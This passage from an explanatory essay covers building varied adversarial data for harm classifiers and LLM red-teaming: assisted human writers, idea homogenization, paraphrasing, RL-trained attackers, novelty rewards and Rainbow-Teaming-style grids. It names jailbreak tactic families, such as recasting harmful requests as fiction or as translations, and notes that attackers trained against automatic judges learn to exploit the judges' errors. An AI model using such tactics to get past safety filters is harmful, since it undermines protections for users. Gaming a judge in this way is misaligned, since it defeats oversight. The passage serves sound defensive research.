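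Most of the concepts in this study were subjects rather than tactics. Typing "injury" into WEAVER would probably return burns and car crashes, while "ways to tell that somebody has been hurt" comes closer to a request for tactics. A programmer in one of the study's two case studies had to narrow the starting concept in a similar way. General questions about summarising code produced generic suggestions, but a question about what beginners find hard in data-visualisation code produced useful ones.

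### Drafts for the writer to edit

Redwood's word-replacement tool proposed single words, but the assistants tested in *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) proposed whole examples. Crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and earned a bonus for each one that fooled a fixed target model. A worker highlighted an answer in the passage, and a language model suggested a question for it. The worker could accept the question, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In some versions the assistant suggested the answer as well.

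The researchers varied how the program chose which suggestion to show. It could offer the question to which the language model gave the highest probability, the one that the target model answered worst, or the one it answered with the least certainty. They collected 2,000 checked questions in each of twenty settings and trained a new model on each set. The table shows five of these settings. In the four where writers had help, the program had been trained on earlier adversarial questions. The last two columns give the F1 scores of the newly trained models.

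| Help for the writer | Seconds per question | Fooling rate | Minutes per success | Score on the hardest adversarial test | Average score on twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.9% | 81 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Likely question | 54.2 | 3.1% | 41 | 29.8 | 56.8 |
| Question that fools the target | 63.9 | 6.3% | 21 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| Answer and likely question | 38.5 | 5.6% | 16 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
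| Answer and question that fools the target | 44.2 | 9.5% | 11 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

Writers with the most help needed 11 minutes for each success instead of 81. Training on their questions also improved scores on the hardest adversarial test. But the average score on the twelve other datasets fell in all fifteen settings that combined an assistant with a target model. After Bartolo and colleagues added 2,000 ordinary questions to every training set, data from only two of the fifteen settings did better than data from unaided writers. The differences are a few points at most, and they describe the results outside the hardest tests as comparable.

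The study did not count tactics. It mistakenly treats a high fooling rate as an indicator of diversity, because a writer with one excellent trick also has a high fooling rate. Among the settings in which writers tried to fool the target model, five pairs differed only in whether the program showed the most likely question or the one that best fooled the target. In all five, choosing questions to fool the target raised the fooling rate and lowered the average score on the twelve datasets. Narrower data would explain the lower scores, though stranger questions could too. In a sixth pair, whose writers had no model to beat, the fooling rate also rose, but the average score rose slightly, from 53.6 to 54.3.

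### Examples that people only approve

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) goes further with AdaTest, a tool whose users rarely write examples themselves. A person starts a topic with a few examples, and GPT-3 writes dozens more like them. The program runs them through the target model and shows the person the few that come closest to failing. The person keeps the valid ones, which GPT-3 then uses to write its next batch.

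Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they typed their own examples into an interface like Dynabench's. The researchers removed near-duplicates from the experts' results before counting, but examples with different wording can still share a tactic. In one person's sequence, every step was a negated compliment, mostly about food. The person started from "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier handled correctly, and three suggestions later reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier rated as positive with 94% confidence.

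AdaTest can also widen a search. A bilingual volunteer looked for translations that gave people the wrong gender. Unaided, the volunteer combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all of them about relatives and professions. With AdaTest, the volunteer found errors involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person working on one task. The students in the WEAVER study had a version of AdaTest in both conditions, and without WEAVER's map they still kept returning to the same clusters. AdaTest seems best at finding more failures near a known one.

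*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a tool that helps people write and test instructions for a language model. The tool searches for new failures and generates variations of known ones in separate steps. It first proposes inputs that the current instructions may not settle. When a user marks an output as wrong and explains why, it generates a small group of similar cases for the user to label. In a study with 16 people, the tool led to larger and richer test sets than a simpler tool did. A project that collects adversarial examples could use the same two steps and count the results of each separately, which would show how much of a growing dataset consists of variations.

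### When every writer gets the same suggestions

An assistant can make each writer's examples more varied but the whole dataset less varied. Suppose 20 writers each use a single tactic, and no two use the same one. The effective number of tactics is 1 for each writer and 20 for the dataset. Then they all get the same assistant, which always suggests one tactic that none of them was using, and each writer follows its suggestions for half of their examples. Each writer now uses two tactics equally, so each writer's effective number rises to 2. But the assistant's tactic makes up half of the dataset and each of the other 20 makes up only 2.5%, so the dataset's effective number falls to 3.8.

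Experiments on ordinary writing have also found that people's work becomes more alike when a language model helps them. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some story writers plot ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another. Similarity rose by 10.7% when writers could see one idea and by 8.9% when they could see five, according to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025). In another experiment, ChatGPT users each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) attributes this to the model proposing similar ideas to different people. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six measurements from studies of this kind and found that AI help lowered the diversity of ideas by an average of 0.86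 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33).

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) also varied what people earned bonuses for. In its two experiments, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use a language model freely. Half could earn a bonus for technical quality, and the other half competed for bonuses for the most original work.

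The texts written with AI were significantly more alike in 19 of 28 comparisons based on embeddings. The model's first complete drafts were far more alike than the versions people submitted, so editing removed much of the similarity. In the stories, it removed nearly all the similarity in wording, but similarities in narrative and style remained. A developer who checks a dataset only for repeated words could therefore miss the effect of writers using the same assistant.

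Among people who used AI to write pitches, those rewarded for originality in a competition produced more varied texts on six of seven measures. The difference was in the same direction in the smaller story experiment but could have been due to chance. People who wrote without AI still produced more varied texts than either AI group. The groups rewarded for originality also wrote slightly worse texts by technical standards.

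This is some of the best available evidence for paying writers for novelty, because the researchers assigned the incentives at random. The benefit is less clear for writers without an assistant. The incentives made no real difference to their stories and increased variety in their pitches on only three of seven measures.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most of this research concerns people who stay in charge of a text while an AI makes suggestions. People who write adversarial examples with an assistant work the same way, although nobody in these studies was trying to fool a classifier. The effect could be even stronger for them, because a storyteller who dislikes a clichéd suggestion has a reason to change it, while an adversarial writer can submit a suggestion unchanged if it already fools the target model.

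One precaution is to have writers think of a tactic before they see any suggestions. This may not be enough, because people in the story experiment planned for up to five minutes without AI and their stories still ended up more alike. Another is to give different writers different assistants. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* recommends varying the persona the model adopts. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants could expose each writer to a wider range of ideas, but could also be distracting. To check whether AI help is making tactics more alike, a project can simply withhold the assistant from a few writers and compare their tactics with everyone else's.

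### Machine-written variants

A program can paraphrase existing examples without a writer, but it adds few tactics. For the label to stay correct, a paraphrase of a harmful example must keep the detail that shows someone is hurt, and in most adversarial examples that detail is also the tactic. If a text reveals a stabbing through a man's darkening trouser leg, the program can change his name, the street and the sword, but removing the darkening cloth may remove the injury too. When every original gets about the same number of paraphrases, each tactic keeps its share of the dataset, so the effective number of tactics stays the same.

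Paraphrasing also takes labelling time. In the injury project, it added about 2,600 injurious examples to the roughly 690 that writers had produced unaided, but labellers had to read nearly 10,000 other paraphrases to find them. Keeping only the paraphrases that the classifier did not flag probably made this worse, because one of the easiest ways for a paraphrase to avoid being flagged is to no longer describe an injury.

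Paraphrases are still useful when a classifier has learned a word such as "wine-colored" instead of the tactic behind it, because training on fifty rewordings may correct this. When dividing the data into training and test sets, the developer should keep each original with its paraphrases, because a test example whose paraphrase is in the training set will make the classifier look better than it is. A measure of coverage should count only the originals, because paraphrases would inflate it too.

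### Attacks written by a trained program

A language model can also be trained to write attacks, usually with reinforcement learning. The model writes a batch of attacks, and each one gets a reward of 1 if it fools the target and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the attacks that scored above the batch average more likely and the others less likely.

A small example shows why this leads to repetition. In a batch of 16 attacks, eight use tactic A, of which four succeed, and eight use tactic B, of which two succeed. The average reward is 6/16, or 0.375, so each success counts as +0.625 and each failure as −0.375.

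- For tactic A, 4 × 0.625 − 4 × 0.375 = +1
- For tactic B, 2 × 0.625 − 6 × 0.375 = −1

The program will use A more often and B less often, even though B fools the target a quarter of the time. As training continues, B may disappear. Even if both tactics worked equally well, chance would make one of them more common. The reward would not bring the other back because it counts only successes, although the developer wanted examples of both.

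A study from November 2026, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this loss in three training runs. One language model attacked a smaller chat model and earned a reward only for success. After every two updates to the attacker, the researcher also retrained the chat model to refuse the attacks that had worked. Throughout training, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of the same 26 harmful requests. The main measure compares how far apart those attacks were with how far apart they had been before training:

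diversity retained = total of the average distances after training / the same total before training

Each average distance is between attacks on the same request, so the variety of the requests does not affect the measure. A value of 1 means no loss. After 24 updates, the three runs retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from almost none to between 58% and 85%. The attacks also grew longer, which affects the measure. Comparing only attacks of similar length gave 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length explains some of the loss but apparently not most of it. Near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% of attacks before training to between 13% and 21%.

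In two runs, the attacks first became more varied, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times the original distance, before they narrowed. The narrowing met the study's criterion only at the last of three scheduled checks. A developer who measured variety after the first few updates would have concluded that training was increasing it.

The study also sorted successful attacks into seven families of tactics. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end. Requests for the harmful content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. The effective number of families, calculated from each family's share of successes, fell from 2.9 to 2.3.

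The runs differed much more by this measure than by the distances between attacks. At the last update, one run had 79% of its successes in a single family, so its effective number of families was about 1.6. In another, four families had shares between 17% and 32%, and the effective number was about 3.9. The two runs had retained almost the same diversity by distance, 0.64 and 0.62. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of attacks and a program assigned the families by comparing embeddings. Even so, they are a reason not to judge a trained attacker's range of tactics by distance alone.

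Retraining the chat model may have slowed the narrowing but did not prevent it. The study had no comparison run with a fixed target and did not try any remedy.

### Rewards for novelty and grids of best examples

Researchers have tried two main remedies. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* cites curiosity-driven red-teaming, which adds a reward for novelty, and work by Beutel and colleagues that rewards attacks for differing from past attempts. A simple version of the rule is:

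reward for a successful attack = 1 + w × novelty

Novelty runs from 0 for a copy of an earlier attack to 1 for something completely different, and the developer chooses the weight w. In the example with two tactics, suppose the program has used A so often that a new attack using A has a novelty of 0.1, while one using B has a novelty of 0.9. With w = 2, the reward for a success is 1.2 with A and 2.8 with B. Since A works half the time and B a quarter of the time, the average reward per attempt is 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B, and the program shifts towards B. As B becomes common, its novelty falls, and A or a third tactic becomes worthwhile again.

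If w, the weight on novelty, is too small, the program still gets the most reward from the tactic it already uses most. If w is too large, the program gets more reward from strange text that occasionally works than from plausible attacks. Measuring novelty is harder than choosing w, as it is with a novelty bonus for paid writers, because a program rewarded for new wording can keep using the same tactic.

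The other remedy is quality-diversity search. The developer divides the possible attacks into a grid, and the program keeps the best example it has found for each cell, so different kinds of attack don't compete with each other. *Rainbow Teaming* applied this approach to language models. A small grid for an injury filter might look like this partway through a search. The figures are invented. Each is the filter's score for the best example so far, and lower scores are better for the attacker.

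| How the reader learns of it | Burn | Broken bone | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 62% | 48% | Empty |
| A later consequence | 9% | 3% | 12% |
| A remark in dialogue | 21% | 7% | 30% |

The program picks an example from the grid, say the broken bone that scores 3%, and asks a language model to turn it into a poisoning that the reader also discovers from a later consequence. If the result scores 6% and still describes a poisoning, it replaces the example that scored 12%. Next, the program might rewrite the plainly stated broken bone, which scored 48%, and replace it with a version that scores 40%. A search for the single lowest score would have discarded both new examples, because it already had one that scored 3%. The grid keeps both as starting points for further changes.

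At a threshold of 5%, only one cell in the grid contains a real success. The weak results in the top row suggest that the filter handles plainly stated injuries well, although the search may not have found an approach that works yet. A developer could assign human writers to that row first.

A program can fill every cell of the grid and still miss tactics. Redwood's researcher fooled the injury classifier with a tender conversation followed by an exploding heart. The sudden change of tone may be what made the example work, but the grid doesn't record it. Because the example states the injury outright, it would go in the top row and compete with every other plain description of the same kind of injury. A single tactic can also fill the whole grid. If the filter scores any archaic prose too low, the program can fill all nine cells with archaic prose.

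More axes would separate more tactics, but each one multiplies the number of cells. Adding an axis with four tones would turn this grid's nine cells into 36, and the program would need more attempts to find a good example for each.

### What people still have to do

Both remedies depend on the program detecting when an attack has succeeded. This is difficult with a harm filter, because a low score is a success only if the text is harmful. A program that rewards low scores alone will produce harmless text, for which a low score is correct.

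Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood tried to get around this by training a language model to attack their injury classifier. They trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the attacker for text on which the two strongly disagreed, since at least one of them had to be wrong. They wanted text describing injuries that a classifier had missed, but often the text was harmless and one classifier had flagged it by mistake. They also report that the attacker's output lost its variety, though they did not measure this carefully before abandoning the approach.

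The attacker also got no reward for text that fooled both classifiers, because such text produced no disagreement. Classifiers that share much of their training data probably share many blind spots too, and the reward did not train the attacker to find them.

A larger language model can now do much of this labelling for a small filter, but an attacker trained against an automatic judge will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. People who understand the material therefore need to check a sample of the attacker's successes throughout training. In one of the AdaTest experiments, political progressives and conservatives looked for acceptable comments that a toxicity filter wrongly flagged. Each side accepted examples written on its behalf by the other side only half as often as examples written by its own members.

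People also have to choose the grid's axes. The program can fill 36 cells without help, but it won't detect that a row is missing. The designer's imagination therefore limits the grid, as it does with grids for human writers, and a faster search doesn't remove that limit. The developer can take the first rows from tactics that people have already used and ask a tool like WEAVER to suggest others. It also helps to keep an "other" row that stores every success instead of only the best one. If someone reading that row finds several examples that work for the same reason, the developer can give that tactic its own row.
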